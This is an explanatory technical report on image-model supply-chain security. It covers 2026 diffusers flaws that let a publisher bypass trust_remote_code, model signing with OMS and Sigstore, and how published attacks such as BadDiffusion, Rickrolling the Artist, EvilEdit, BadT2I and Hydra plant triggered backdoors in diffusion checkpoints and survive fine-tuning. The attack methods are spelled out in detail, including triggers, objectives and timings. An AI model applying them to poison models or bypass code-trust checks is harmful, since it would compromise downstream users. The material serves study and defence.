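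Some model hashes don't depend on the values of the weights. DiffSynth-Studio, a program for running and training image models, computes one from only the names and shapes of the blocks of weights. This hash can help identify the type of model in a file, but a clean model and a backdoored copy would have the same hash.

### The Diffusers flaws of 2026

A program that asks for a branch can receive two different versions even within a single download. This was the cause of CVE-2026-45804, one of the flaws in Hugging Face's diffusers library that became public in 2026. (CVE numbers come from a public catalogue of software flaws.)

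Diffusers is supposed to run a repository's own Python code only if the user allows it with the trust_remote_code option. *PYSEC-2026-2446* (2026), an entry in OSV's database of open-source vulnerabilities, describes how a publisher could bypass this restriction. The library first downloaded the configuration file and checked whether it mentioned custom code, then requested the rest of the repository separately. Unless the user had named a revision, each request fetched the latest commit on the main branch. A publisher who changed the repository between the two requests could pass the check with one commit and have the library run code from the next.

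Zaban and Shani (2026), the Zafran Security researchers who found the flaw, measured the gap at about 0.3 seconds in *FaceHugger*, and OSV gives about 0.5. An attacker could hardly time the change to catch a particular victim, but if he made it often enough on a popular repository, some downloads would fall into the gap by chance. Users who already had the files on their computers were safe from this attack. In July, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, assessed exploitation as being at the proof-of-concept stage (MITRE, *CVE-2026-45804*, 2026).

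Requesting a specific commit hash would have prevented the attack. According to OSV, the flaw doesn't apply in that case, because both requests return the same content. Naming a branch would not have helped, and naming a tag would have helped only as long as the publisher didn't move the tag.

Pinning would not have prevented the other flaws from being exploited. In CVE-2026-44827, the library's check for custom code and its loader used different rules to recognise that code, so a repository containing a file with a certain name could pass the check and still have its code run. The attack did not require anything to change during the download, so a user who had pinned that commit would still have received the malicious code.

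GitHub's *GHSA-98H9-4798-4Q5V* (2026) describes three more cases, covered by CVE-2026-44513. In one, the user loaded a model from one repository and custom code from another, and the library searched the wrong repository's file list. In the other two, the user loaded the model from a local folder, and the library skipped the check, whether the malicious code was on the hub or already in the folder. This complicates the advice to keep a copy. Loading from a local folder protected users from CVE-2026-45804, but in the same versions of diffusers it also bypassed the safeguard against custom code.

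For people who can't upgrade, GitHub's advisory recommends searching local copies for unexpected Python files before loading them. Pinning helps here because the search result is valid only while the files stay the same.

The complete fix for all of these flaws is to upgrade to diffusers 0.38.0 or later. Hugging Face released that version on 30 April 2026 according to Zaban and Shani, or on 1 May according to Infosecurity Magazine. The library now runs its check at the point all custom code must pass through before it loads. Many people had reason to upgrade, since The Hacker News (2026) reported more than 8.1 million downloads of the library in July alone.

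Zaban and Shani also found a related flaw in transformers, Hugging Face's library for language models. After a user agrees to run a repository's code, the library in some cases fetches a newer version than the one she approved. It prints a warning to check the new files, then runs them anyway. A proper pin would make the library stop instead. Hugging Face's security team has acknowledged the flaw.

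### Signing a model

A user who follows a model through ten releases needs ten trustworthy digests, but if the releases are digitally signed, she needs to know only who signs them. The publisher signs each release with a private key, which is a secret number, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Nobody without the private key can produce a valid signature for an altered model.

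The main format for signing models is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, by Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, describes a program that computes a digest of every file in the model, lists the digests in a manifest and signs the manifest. The program saves the signature in a separate file, so the model files don't change. To verify the model, the user's program recomputes the digests, compares them with the manifest, and checks the signature and the signer's identity.

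Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates this with an IBM language model. Red Hat signs the model, verifies it successfully, and then deletes the configuration file. The next verification fails with a "signature mismatch" because the set of files no longer matches the manifest, even though the weights are intact.

Red Hat gives a good reason for signing the whole set. If a publisher signed each file separately, someone could combine files from different releases and every signature would still be valid. In an image model, they could pair an old text encoder with a new denoiser, a combination the publisher never tested.

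OMS accepts several kinds of keys and certificates. Its developers recommend Sigstore, a free signing service, because few publishers want to guard a private key for years. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains the steps. The publisher logs in through an existing account, such as a GitHub account. Sigstore issues a certificate that ties a signing key to that account and remains valid just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore then records the signature and certificate in a public log. Users can verify the signature long after the certificate has expired, because the log shows that the model was signed while the certificate was valid. The publisher can also watch the log for models that a dishonest employee has signed in its name.

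The user still has to know which identity to expect. In Red Hat's example, the verification command includes the signer's email address and the service that confirms it. If Open-OSS had signed its fake Privacy Filter with its own account, the signature would have been valid, and verification would have exposed the fraud only to users who checked for OpenAI's signature.

Unlike a digest published on a hub, a signature works for releases that didn't exist when the user decided whom to trust. It also protects against a dishonest or compromised hub, which could replace both a file and the digest on its page but couldn't forge the developer's signature. A digest is still better for a user who wants exactly the version she has tested, because an older release with a known fault also has a valid signature, and an attacker could offer her that one.

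### Which hubs sign models

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed all the models that it publishes itself in its NGC catalogue, and it describes itself as the first major model hub to offer this. Each signed model's page has a "Signed" badge, and users can download NVIDIA's certificate and verify the files themselves.

Kaggle's position is less clear. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) first describes model signing as integrated into both NGC and Kaggle, but later calls the Kaggle work an experiment and a prototype. In this design, the site signs each model automatically during upload, using the identity of the uploader's account. That suits hobbyists, who would have nothing new to learn. It would also let people check that a series of merges came from the same pseudonymous account, even without knowing who owns it. But an intruder who took over the account would also get valid signatures automatically,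 whereas if the publisher kept a signing key at home, the intruder would have to steal that too.

Publishers can upload an OMS signature file to a Hugging Face repository like any other file, and users can verify it locally. In April 2025, Red Hat was still hoping for integration with the hub. The "Verified" label on some Hugging Face commits is not a signature over a manifest of the model's files. Civitai's description of a model version includes six kinds of hash and pickle and virus scan results, but no signature.

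Model signing is most advanced at a company that signs its own products, and least developed on the hubs where strangers exchange merges and LoRAs. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) announced the first stable version of the signing software in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*. They wanted people to check signatures when a model is uploaded to a hub, deployed or used to make another model. Someone merging four models would then have to check four signatures before merging and sign the result.

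### A backdoor that passes every check

Suppose the watercolour hobbyist finds an adapter for misty landscapes on Civitai. It draws them well, but its maker has trained it to add a company's logo whenever the prompt contains a certain rare phrase. She downloads it on 1 March and records its full SHA-256 digest. The digest matches when she downloads the adapter again on a new computer in June, and again a year later. She has done each check correctly, but the matches show only that the file is unchanged since March, when it already contained the backdoor.

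A signature from the adapter's maker wouldn't have helped her, because it would have been genuine. An honest publisher could also sign a merge without knowing that one of its parents contained a backdoor, and that signature would be genuine too. Red Hat lists protection against model and dataset poisoning among the benefits of signing, but a signature can protect only against changes made after signing, not against poisoned data that the model was already trained on.

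After 1 March, the pin does protect her from a thief who takes over the maker's account, a stranger who registers the name after the maker has left, or a maker who later turns dishonest. She has to judge one file instead of trusting an account indefinitely. The pin also keeps any test of the model's behaviour useful, because a result for one digest applies to every copy with that digest and to no other file.

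Pinning a version also blocks corrections. If the publisher discovers the backdoor and uploads a clean version, the user's program will keep loading the old one, and will reject the new one if it receives it, until she updates the pin. She therefore needs some way of hearing about problems with the models she has pinned.

### Harmless changes that break a match

A digest can also change completely when a model's behaviour hardly changes, as with the FP16 version of Stable Diffusion v1.5. Converting a model from 32-bit numbers to FP16 halves the file size and rounds the weights, with an error of at most 0.05% for most of them. A weight of 0.1, for example, becomes about 0.09998.

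Pruning also changes the digest. On the hubs, a "pruned" checkpoint is usually one from which the publisher has removed data used only for further training. The "emaonly" in the name of Runway's file means that it contains only the averaged weights used to generate images. Even editing the metadata in a safetensors header changes the digest, although the loaded weights are exactly the same.

Hashing each block of weights separately lets a user check whether the weights have changed, even if the notes stored in the file have been edited. For GGUF, a common format for compressed models, *llama-gguf-hash* can compute one hash for the model and one for each block, so a user can see which blocks differ. The method doesn't help when a model is converted to a different precision, because this changes the numbers in nearly every block.

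Many people run converted models, such as abenzerps's popular compressed, uncensored version of Qwen-Image. Its digest can't match that of any file from Alibaba, and the mismatch would look the same whether abenzerps had only compressed and uncensored the model or had also added a backdoor. Users who see a mismatch after every harmless conversion may well start to ignore mismatches.

For a plain conversion, the safest course is for the user to download the original, check its digest or signature, and convert it herself. She can then pin the converted file too. But this requires the original, and a merge from Civitai is often made from several models, some of which its maker may not have named.

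## How backdoors are put into image checkpoints

The misty-landscape adapter passed every check because its maker added the backdoor before anyone recorded a digest. An attacker can do the same to a whole checkpoint. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weights model, so the attacker only needs a way to change them. Researchers have published several methods for image models since 2022. Some alter the denoiser and others the text encoder, and the fastest takes about a second.

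### What the attacker wants the model to do

An attacker wants the model to work normally until the trigger appears. Write $f_\theta$ for the clean model and $f_{\theta'}$ for the altered one. An ordinary input is $x$, the same input with the trigger added is $x \oplus t$, and the attacker's target is $y^*$. With $d$ as a measure of how far two outputs differ, the attacker looks for weights $\theta'$ that minimise

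$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[d(f_{\theta'}(x),\, f_\theta(x))\big] \;+\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[d(f_{\theta'}(x \oplus t),\, y^*)\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_x$ means an average over many inputs. The left-hand term is small when the altered model treats ordinary inputs as the clean model does, and the right-hand term is small when triggered inputs produce the target. The number $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms. The published methods differ in which part of the model they change and what they compare, but nearly all have these two aims.

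The left-hand term pushes the image from every ordinary prompt towards what the clean model would have generated, so sample images don't reveal the backdoor.

A good quality score doesn't show that a model is free of backdoors. In *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?*, Chou, Chen and Ho (2022) considered a user who measures a downloaded model's FID and accepts the model only if the score is as good as advertised. Many of their backdoored models would have passed. Some scored better than the clean model they started from, by about 10% in a test with faces. The attack included further training on ordinary pictures, which probably explains the improvement.

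### Triggers in the starting noise

Chou and his colleagues described their work on the BadDiffusion attack as the first study of backdoors in diffusion models. They used unconditional models, which take no prompt and generate random images of whatever they were trained on, such as faces. The trigger therefore has to be in the starting noise or in an image that someone gives the model to work on.

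A diffusion model learns by watching pictures dissolve into noise and practising the way back. BadDiffusion adds a second route for the attacker's target. Apart from the random noise, a clean training picture $x_0$ and the target $x_0^*$ fade like this:

$$\text{clean: } \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 \qquad\qquad \text{backdoored: } \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0^* + \big(1-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\big)\,r$$

The value $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the noise increases, and $r$ is a picture containing the trigger. The clean picture gradually becomes plain noise, while the target becomes noise containing the trigger. The denoiser learns to reverse both processes, so it draws a face from plain noise and the target from noise containing the trigger. In one demonstration, the trigger was a pair of eyeglasses and the target was a picture of a cat. The attack does not change the program that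 runs the denoising steps.

The attacker has to control the training but doesn't need to train a model from scratch. Chou and colleagues added backdoors by fine-tuning models that Google had published. This took an eighth as many passes through the data as training from scratch and produced better clean images.

Another group developed TrojDiff at about the same time. According to the survey *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* (2024), TrojDiff can blend an entire picture into the noise as its trigger, whereas BadDiffusion uses a smaller pattern. TrojDiff also sets the trigger's strength separately at each step, while BadDiffusion reuses the model's own noise schedule. *DiffSafeMerge* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later attack, VillanDiffusion, covers several types of diffusion model and several samplers, which are the procedures that carry out the denoising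 steps. Users switch between samplers freely, so a backdoor that worked with only one would often fail.

Noise triggers are a small risk for someone like the watercolour hobbyist, because her program draws its starting noise at random and the chance that it contains the attacker's pattern is negligible. A service that repairs damaged photographs is more exposed because strangers supply the pictures. When Chou et al. tested this kind of repair, the model produced the target whenever the damaged picture contained the trigger.

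The researchers also found a simple countermeasure by accident. Keeping the model's running estimate of the image within the normal range of pixel values at every step largely disables the backdoor and hardly changes clean images. They tested this on small images and did not expect it to stop more advanced attacks.

### A sabotaged text encoder

Most models on the image hubs take a text prompt, so an attacker can use words or characters in the prompt as the trigger. Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022), in *Rickrolling the Artist*, put a backdoor in Stable Diffusion by altering only its text encoder.

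"Rickrolling the Artist" describes a backdoor in the text encoder. The attacker starts with two copies of the public encoder, keeps one fixed as a reference, and trains the other to match its output on ordinary prompts. When a prompt contains the trigger, the trained copy instead gives the reference's output for a different prompt chosen by the attacker. The denoiser works normally but draws the attacker's prompt. In the paper's example, a user asks for boats on a lake and gets a picture of Rick Astley. A milder version changes only one aspect of the picture, such as its style.

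The trigger in that example is a single Cyrillic letter that looks the same as a Latin one. Users are unlikely to type it by accident, but they might unknowingly paste it in from a malicious tool for improving prompts.

The attacker needs the text encoder and a collection of English text, but no pictures, access to the original training data or knowledge of the victim's software. Struppek and colleagues could insert one backdoor in less than two minutes.

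A text encoder is a good place for a backdoor because many models use the same one, and people usually install it without training it further, so the backdoor doesn't have to survive fine-tuning. *TWIST* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which describes an attack on text encoders, reported that the most popular text encoder on Civitai had been downloaded 114,700 times.

The same technique can also be used legitimately, to erase the meaning of words connected with nudity or violence from an encoder so that the model no longer draws such content on request. A changed text encoder is therefore not in itself a sign of sabotage.

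### Teaching the model a wrong name

Hobbyists often teach a model a new subject, such as their own dog, by supplying a handful of photographs and a name. The model then draws that dog when the name appears in a prompt. This is called personalisation, and two well-known methods are DreamBooth and textual inversion.

Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, turned personalization into an attack by pairing the trigger with pictures of something else. They tried new words and words already in the model's vocabulary as triggers. New words worked much better and were harder to notice, and people would rarely type them by accident.

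The attacker needs the model and five or six pictures, and the work takes about two minutes. The DreamBooth version changes the whole denoiser and has more side effects than the other text-triggered attacks. *EvilEdit* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports an FID of 21.06 after this attack, compared with 16.16 for the clean model. A user who compared it with the original might notice slightly worse pictures, but on a hub full of amateur fine-tunes, a small loss of quality would probably not arouse suspicion.

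### Editing the weights directly

EvilEdit, the attack that gave the paper its title, involves no training at all. It changes the layers through which the denoiser receives the prompt, known as cross-attention. In each of these layers, matrices multiply the text encoder's output for the prompt, and the results steer the picture. If $W$ is one of these matrices, EvilEdit replaces it with a matrix $W^*$ for which

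$$W^* c_{\text{trigger}} \approx W c_{\text{target}}$$

where $c$ is the text encoder's output for the trigger or the target. The altered denoiser responds to the trigger as the clean one would respond to the target.

The method also keeps $W^*$ close to $W$, so that the model responds normally to other prompts. If the trigger is a phrase, the method also preserves the model's response to each word on its own. In one demonstration, the prompt "beautiful cat" produced a picture of a gun, but the model still drew ordinary cats and beautiful flowers. $W^*$ has an exact formula, so calculating it requires no trial images.

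Wang and colleagues inserted a backdoor in one second by changing 2.2% of the denoiser's weights. The FID rose only from 16.16 to 16.29. They also put five backdoors into one model and still measured a 99.5% success rate, though they warn that adding more eventually makes the model unusable.

This kind of editing also began as a legitimate tool for correcting a model's assumptions and outdated facts without retraining. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) builds on it to create a backdoor that responds to a prompt's meaning instead of a fixed word. TWIST applies the idea to the text encoder, where it changes 2.4 million weights in 25 seconds.

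The EvilEdit paper compares the resources needed for backdoor attacks on Stable Diffusion v1.5. One of these attacks, BadT2I, fine-tunes the denoiser on doctored image-caption pairs (*Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning*, 2023).

| Attack | Part changed | Data used | Time | Weights changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling the Artist | Text encoder | 635,561 captions | 64 seconds | 123 million |
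| BadT2I | Denoiser | 500 samples | 12.2 hours | 860 million |
| Personalisation | Denoiser | 6 pictures | 144 seconds | 860 million |
| EvilEdit | Cross-attention matrices in the denoiser | None | 1 second | 19.2 million |

Compute is no longer much of a barrier to backdooring diffusion models. Three of the four attacks took less than three minutes each. *STEDiff*, a more recent paper, describes such attacks as still difficult because they usually need a lot of time and memory for fine-tuning, but of the four, that description fits only BadT2I.

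The attacker still has to get people to download the file. Wang and his co-authors give the example of an account called "runwaym1", which differs from Runway's by one character. Comparing the file's hash with an earlier record of the original's would expose this trick, but no earlier record exists for a new fine-tune that the attacker publishes under his own name.

### Why the success rates disagree

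Several papers have tested the same attacks, often with very different results. The table gives attack success rates in per cent. Both Lyu and colleagues and *LoRango* (2026) compared the older attacks with their own, which use LoRA adapters.

| Source of the test | Base model | Rickrolling | BadT2I | Personalisation | EvilEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | SD v1.5 | 98.4 | 47.5 | 69.8 | 100 |
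| Li and colleagues, one trigger and target | SD v1.5 | 91 | – | 100 | 0 |
| Lyu and colleagues | SD v1.5 | – | 75.2 | 82.5 | 98.3 |
| Li and colleagues, one trigger and target | SD v2.1 | 0 | – | 96 | 0 |
| Li and colleagues, one trigger and target | SDXL | 79 | – | 50 | 13 |
| *LoRango* | SDXL | – | 54.1 | 89.6 | 73.2 |

Little of this is due to chance. Wang and his co-authors generated 1,000 images for each rate, so a rate near 70% is accurate to about three percentage points. The *LoRango* rates are more precise because they come from 3,000 images each.

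How well a backdoor attack works also depends on the base model. An attack that works on Stable Diffusion v1.5 may not transfer well to SDXL, which has two text encoders and a much larger denoiser. BadT2I and EvilEdit both did worse in *LoRango*'s tests on SDXL than in Lyu and colleagues' tests on v1.5. The personalisation attack did better on SDXL, however, so SDXL isn't harder to attack with every method.

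The rates disagree most for EvilEdit on v1.5, at 100%, 98.3% and 0%. Wang et al. used the trigger "beautiful cat" and the target "zebra", and put the trigger into one short sentence. Li et al. used "dog" and "cat" in 50 different sentences. Varied prompts may weaken EvilEdit, because it matches the trigger to the target outside any longer sentence, while a text encoder's output for a word depends partly on the words around it. But the EvilEdit paper also shows the backdoor working in longer prompts, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Li et al. suggest that the matrix calculation is unstable and works for only some targets. Their EvilEdit average of 12.75% over several targets is consistent with this.

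EvilEdit may have moved the pictures some way towards the target even though its success rate was 0%, meaning that the classifier accepted none of them as a cat. In the test by Li and his co-authors, the combined CLIP score, which measures how well pictures match their intended descriptions, rose from 29.78 for the clean model to 31.97 after EvilEdit, compared with 39.06 for TWIST.

The choice of judge also affects the rates. Wang and his co-authors used an image classifier with a fixed list of categories, while Lyu and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro. This difference may explain part of the gap between 47.5% and 75.2% for BadT2I, but it can't explain all such gaps. Lyu and colleagues reported 99.6% for the adapter attack MasqLoRA, while *LoRango*, which also used Gemini 2.5 Pro, measured 90.3% on SDXL.

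*LoRango* cautions that the attacks it compares use different kinds of trigger. It lists 2.57 billion changed weights for EvilEdit, as many as the entire SDXL denoiser contains, although EvilEdit changes only the cross-attention matrices. Either the entry is wrong or the test used a different version of the method.

In each of these comparisons, the paper's own attack performs best. This can happen without dishonesty, because researchers know how to tune their own method and have less reason to spend weeks tuning someone else's. A low success rate for a rival method is therefore weak evidence that the method doesn't work.

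Struppek and his co-authors doubted that a success rate suits image generation, because a picture can show the target partly or in an unexpected form. Instead, they measured how similar the encoder's outputs were for different triggered prompts. If a backdoor replaces every prompt with the same hidden one, these outputs should be almost identical.

The highest success rates are more useful than the averages for judging the risk. An attacker doesn't need a method that works for every trigger and target on every model, because he can test a file before publishing it and discard the attempts that fail. On v1.5, at least one research group measured 98% or more for each of Rickrolling, personalisation and EvilEdit.

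### Poisoning without a trigger

In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with the pictures or captions that somebody else will use for training. This is one way to create a backdoor, and the two are often confused, but poisoning can also change a model's behaviour for everyone. Struppek and his co-authors treat backdoors as a special case of targeted poisoning in which the behaviour depends on a hidden trigger.

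Suppose someone adds a small company logo to many of the paintings a watercolour hobbyist uses to train her model. The model may start to paint the logo into landscapes even when the prompt doesn't ask for it. Silent Branding describes this kind of attack, which needs no trigger such as a secret word.

Sample images can expose trigger-free poisoning. If a poisoned model puts a logo in 5% of its pictures, a user who generates 59 has a 95% chance of getting at least one with the logo, though she still has to notice it and realise that it isn't an accident. A backdoored model would give her 59 clean pictures unless one of her prompts contained the trigger.

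The boundary becomes unclear when the trigger is an ordinary word. Li and his co-authors describe a model that draws only Pepsi products when someone asks for a cola. This meets their definition of a backdoor, but anyone who asked for a cola would see the result. It would also be easy to deny, since a model can favour one brand because that brand was common in its training pictures. Many of the tests behind the success rates use triggers like this. A model that draws a cat whenever someone types "dog" shows that an attack works, but users would discover it within minutes.

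### Whether anyone has done it

Researchers made the image backdoors described here for their own experiments. It is still unclear whether anyone has published a deliberately backdoored image model on a hub and used it against real users.

The nearest case in this literature is a text model. Li et al. cite research that identified a toxic-comment classifier on Hugging Face, with more than 33,000 downloads in a month, as highly likely to contain a backdoor. The backdoor is only suspected, and the case is not direct evidence about image models.

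A lack of reports would be weak evidence that no backdoored image models exist. The hubs generally don't check weights for backdoors, and a user who sets off a trigger by accident will probably blame the model's usual mistakes. Suppose that 50 backdoored models were in circulation and each had a 1% chance of being discovered and reported in a given year. The chance of a year without any report would be

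$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$$

The 1% is an invented figure, but it shows that silence could easily continue even if there were dozens of such models.

Even a user who suspected a backdoor would find it hard to prove. She would have to identify the trigger, show that it repeatedly produced the same target, and show that the parent model did not respond the same way. This evidence still would not show that someone planted the association deliberately, because a hobbyist who mislabelled some training pictures could create it by mistake.

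One reason to think image backdoors are rare is that thieves can make more money from other malicious files. Those files can steal passwords and cryptocurrency from anyone who opens them, as the fake Privacy Filter did. A backdoor that inserts an advertisement or propaganda into some pictures earns its maker much less, and he can't easily tell how often it has worked. This argument applies mainly to thieves, and is less reassuring about someone who wants to spread propaganda or discredit a popular model and could now add the backdoor in a second.

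## Whether backdoors survive fine-tuning

Many people fine-tune a downloaded checkpoint before using it. The watercolour hobbyist trained her base model on a few hundred paintings unrelated to any backdoor. Experiments since 2023 suggest that she shouldn't count on this training to remove any backdoor in the base model, though the outcome depends on the kind of backdoor and on which part of the model she trained.

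### Why clean training can miss a backdoor

A toy model with two weights shows the basic reason:

$$y = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$$

$x_1$ stands for the ordinary content of a prompt, and $x_2$ is 1 if the prompt contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. In a clean model $w_2$ would be 0, but an attacker has set it to 5. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes each weight in proportion to the model's error times that weight's input. Clean examples never contain the trigger, so $x_2$ is always 0 and $w_2$ stays at 5, however long training lasts and however much $w_1$ changes.

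The backdoor fades quickly if the training data also include examples that contain the trigger but have the correct answer. If $w_1$ is already right and each step removes a fifth of the remaining error, $w_2$ falls from 5 to 4 after one step and to about 0.54 after ten.

A real denoiser has hundreds of millions of weights, and few if any of them serve only the trigger. Let $\theta$ be the weights before fine-tuning, $\Delta\theta$ the change that fine-tuning makes, and $x \oplus t$ a prompt with the trigger. For a small change,

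$$f_{\theta+\Delta\theta}(x \oplus t) \approx f_\theta(x \oplus t) + J(x \oplus t)\,\Delta\theta$$

The Jacobian $J$ is a table of how much each output value changes when each weight changes slightly. If fine-tuning moves the weights mostly in directions that hardly affect the triggered output, the last term is small and the backdoor survives.

With plain gradient descent, each clean example $x_k$ adds $-\eta J(x_k)^\top g_k$ to the weights, where $\eta$ is the step size and $g_k$ shows how the output should change to reduce the error. Substituting this gives

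$$J(x \oplus t)\,\Delta\theta \approx -\eta \sum_k J(x \oplus t)\,J(x_k)^\top g_k$$

The sum is small if the triggered prompt and the clean examples depend on different directions in the weights, because the product of the two Jacobians is then close to zero. It is also small if the model already handles the clean examples well, so that the corrections $g_k$ are small or cancel out. Attackers usually create the second condition by training the altered model to match the clean one on ordinary prompts.

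### When the argument fails

The approximation holds only for small changes. Long training, or training in large steps, changes the Jacobian, so the formula no longer predicts much about the triggered output.

A backdoor also fails when the training captions happen to contain its trigger. Someone who fine-tunes a model on photographs with captions such as "a cool car" may erase a backdoor with the trigger "cool car" without knowing it existed. For an attacker, this is another drawback of using a common phrase as the trigger, besides the greater risk that users discover it.

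Captions that only resemble the trigger may have some effect too. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* describes SemBD, a backdoor that responds to a whole scene, such as a cat chasing a butterfly in a garden, however the user words it. On Stable Diffusion v1.5, prompts that left out the setting still triggered it 17.8% of the time, while unrelated prompts never did. Fine-tuning on clean pictures of cats chasing butterflies in other settings would probably change some of the weights the backdoor uses.

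The training method also affects whether a backdoor survives. Many training programs use Adam, which rescales its steps so that a weight with a weak but steady gradient can move as far as one with a strong gradient. Clean training with Adam may therefore disturb a backdoor more than the formula predicts. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step regardless of the data, has less effect. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay setting of 0.01, 10,000 steps shrink a weight by only about 0.1%.

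Sometimes a backdoor survives fine-tuning but its target looks different. If the trigger turns dogs into cats and the user fine-tunes the model on watercolours, a triggered prompt may produce a watercolour cat. Someone relying on a pixel-based score could then wrongly conclude that the backdoor was gone.

### The BadT2I experiment

*Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning*, the 2023 paper on the BadT2I attack, includes an early test of backdoor persistence. The researchers planted several kinds of backdoor in Stable Diffusion v1.4. One put a small picture in the upper left corner of the image, another swapped one object for a different one, and a third changed the style, for example to a black-and-white photograph. During the attack, they also trained the denoiser to match the output of a fixed clean copy on ordinary captions.

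The researchers tested persistence with a backdoor that puts a landscape patch in the corner of triggered images. They trained the backdoor for 4,000 steps, then fine-tuned the model on LAION-Aesthetics, a large collection of captioned web images. They compared three kinds of captions and measured the mean squared error (MSE) between the corner of each triggered image and the attacker's patch. A low MSE means the backdoor still works.

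| Captions during fine-tuning | What happened to the backdoor |
|---|---|
| Ordinary captions | MSE still only 0.068 after 10,000 steps |
| Trigger at a random position in some captions | MSE rose gradually as the backdoor weakened |
| Trigger at the start of some captions, as in the attack | MSE quickly rose to the level of a clean model |

An MSE can't be converted into an attack success rate. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an MSE of 0.068 means a typical difference of about 0.26 per pixel, so the patch may not have been a perfect copy. But the rows differ clearly, and the difference matches the toy model. The weights responsible for the patch changed little until the training captions contained the trigger.

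The test favoured the backdoor in two respects. First, it used corner patches, the most reliable kind of BadT2I backdoor, with success rates of up to 98.8%, compared with at most 73% for objects and 75.7% for styles. Second, the fine-tuning images came from the same collection as the attack images, so the model had little new to learn and its weights presumably changed little. Teaching a model a new style, as a hobbyist might, requires a bigger change.

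However, few hobbyists train for as long. The researchers used 16 pictures per step to plant their backdoors. If they also used 16 per step for fine-tuning, 10,000 steps would have taken 160,000 pictures, counting repeats. A hobbyist who goes through 300 paintings ten times uses 3,000.

### Why the remedy requires the trigger

Putting the trigger into captions works because the captions are paired with ordinary pictures, so the model learns that the extra word or character has no effect on the image. The user must know the trigger to do this. BadT2I's results suggest that the user should also know its position, since the right trigger worked much more slowly at random positions.

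A user can't easily cover every possible trigger in her captions. The text encoder of Stable Diffusion v1.5 has a vocabulary of about 49,000 tokens, which are words and pieces of words. A determined user could put each token into a caption, but there are about 2.4 billion ordered pairs, and a trigger can be longer than two tokens. It may also not be a fixed string. In *Towards Invisible Backdoor Attack on Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a sentence structure as the trigger, which no list of suspicious words would include, and reported a 97.5% success rate.

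A user who knew the trigger could type it, see the target and throw the model away. Retraining would make sense mainly for someone who had already built a lot on the model or had no clean version to go back to.

### Results from newer attacks

SemBD's attack success rate stayed above 90% throughout clean fine-tuning of Stable Diffusion v1.5, both when all of the denoiser's weights were trained and when LoRA was used. This is more direct evidence of survival than BadT2I's MSE, and SemBD's backdoor changes what the picture shows instead of pasting something into a corner.

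They also tried pruning, which here means setting a share of the model's weights to zero. With 30% of the weights zeroed, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. At 40% its success rate fell to 63%, and at 50% to zero, but by then the model's image quality was ruined, with FID up from 23.83 to 47.53.

*Awakening the Hydra* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) reports less lasting results. It considers checkpoints that pass through many hands, where several attackers might each add backdoors without knowing about the others. These backdoors can interfere with one another and spoil ordinary images. The paper's method, Hydra, ties each trigger to one concept, so that, for example, a prompt for sunglasses produces a sandwich if it contains the trigger. Hydra selects triggers that disturb other concepts as little as possible, trains the text encoder to keep triggered prompts distinct, and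 then trains the encoder and denoiser together.

With eight attackers and 500 pairs of concepts in one copy of Stable Diffusion v1.5, human judges found the target in 97.5% of triggered images. Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned a model containing Hydra backdoors. The backdoors' success rate fell gradually, whether they trained all the weights or used LoRA, while the response to ordinary prompts stayed fairly stable. LoRA weakened the backdoors less, especially in the later stages of training.

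One likely reason is that a LoRA adapter's rank limits it to changing each layer in a few directions, so it is less likely to disturb the backdoor. Hydra's decline and SemBD's persistence don't necessarily conflict, because Hydra puts many backdoors into a model at once. Training may also have moved the weights further in one test than in the other, which can't be determined from the number of steps alone.

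Wang and colleagues also applied Hydra and five other attacks to the same model, one after another. The others included Rickrolling the Artist, EvilEdit and Nightshade, which poisons training pictures. The percentages below show how often Hydra's triggers still worked at the end of the sequence.

| Hydra's place in the sequence | Human judges | Automatic check |
|---|---|---|
| No other attacks | 98.8 | 96.2 |
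| First, with five attacks after it | 89.2 | 85.1 |
| Fourth, with two attacks after it | 93.4 | 91.1 |
| Last | 97.9 | 95.4 |

When Hydra was applied first, each later attack cut its remaining success rate by about 2%. The human-judged figures are rough because each comes from a random sample of 100 images with one judge per image, but the automatic check ranks the cases in the same order. Most of the other attacks held up less well when they were applied first. Rickrolling, EvilEdit and two others often lost much of their effect as more attacks followed. These later changes were attacks, not clean fine-tuning, and some directly altered the same text encoder, but they still show that later contributors can remove a backdoor without looking for it.

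A LoRA adapter in its own file can't permanently repair a backdoored base model, because it leaves the base weights $W$ unchanged. The combined weights are $W + sBA$, where $s$ sets the adapter's strength. If the adapter at full strength happens to suppress the backdoor, part of the effect may return at half strength, and all of it returns when the user switches the adapter off.

### When the backdoor is in a part that nobody trains

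The gradient argument concerns weights that training could change but mostly doesn't. A backdoor in the text encoder often survives because training never updates the encoder at all. The usual training setup for Stable Diffusion freezes the text encoder and the image decoder and trains only the denoiser. If the hobbyist trains this way, the text encoder's weights stay bit-for-bit identical.

Suppose that her base model contains an encoder with a Rickrolling backdoor. With $T$ for the clean encoder, $T'$ for the altered one, $y$ for the user's prompt and $y^*$ for the attacker's, the backdoor amounts to

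$$T'(y \oplus t) \approx T(y^*)$$

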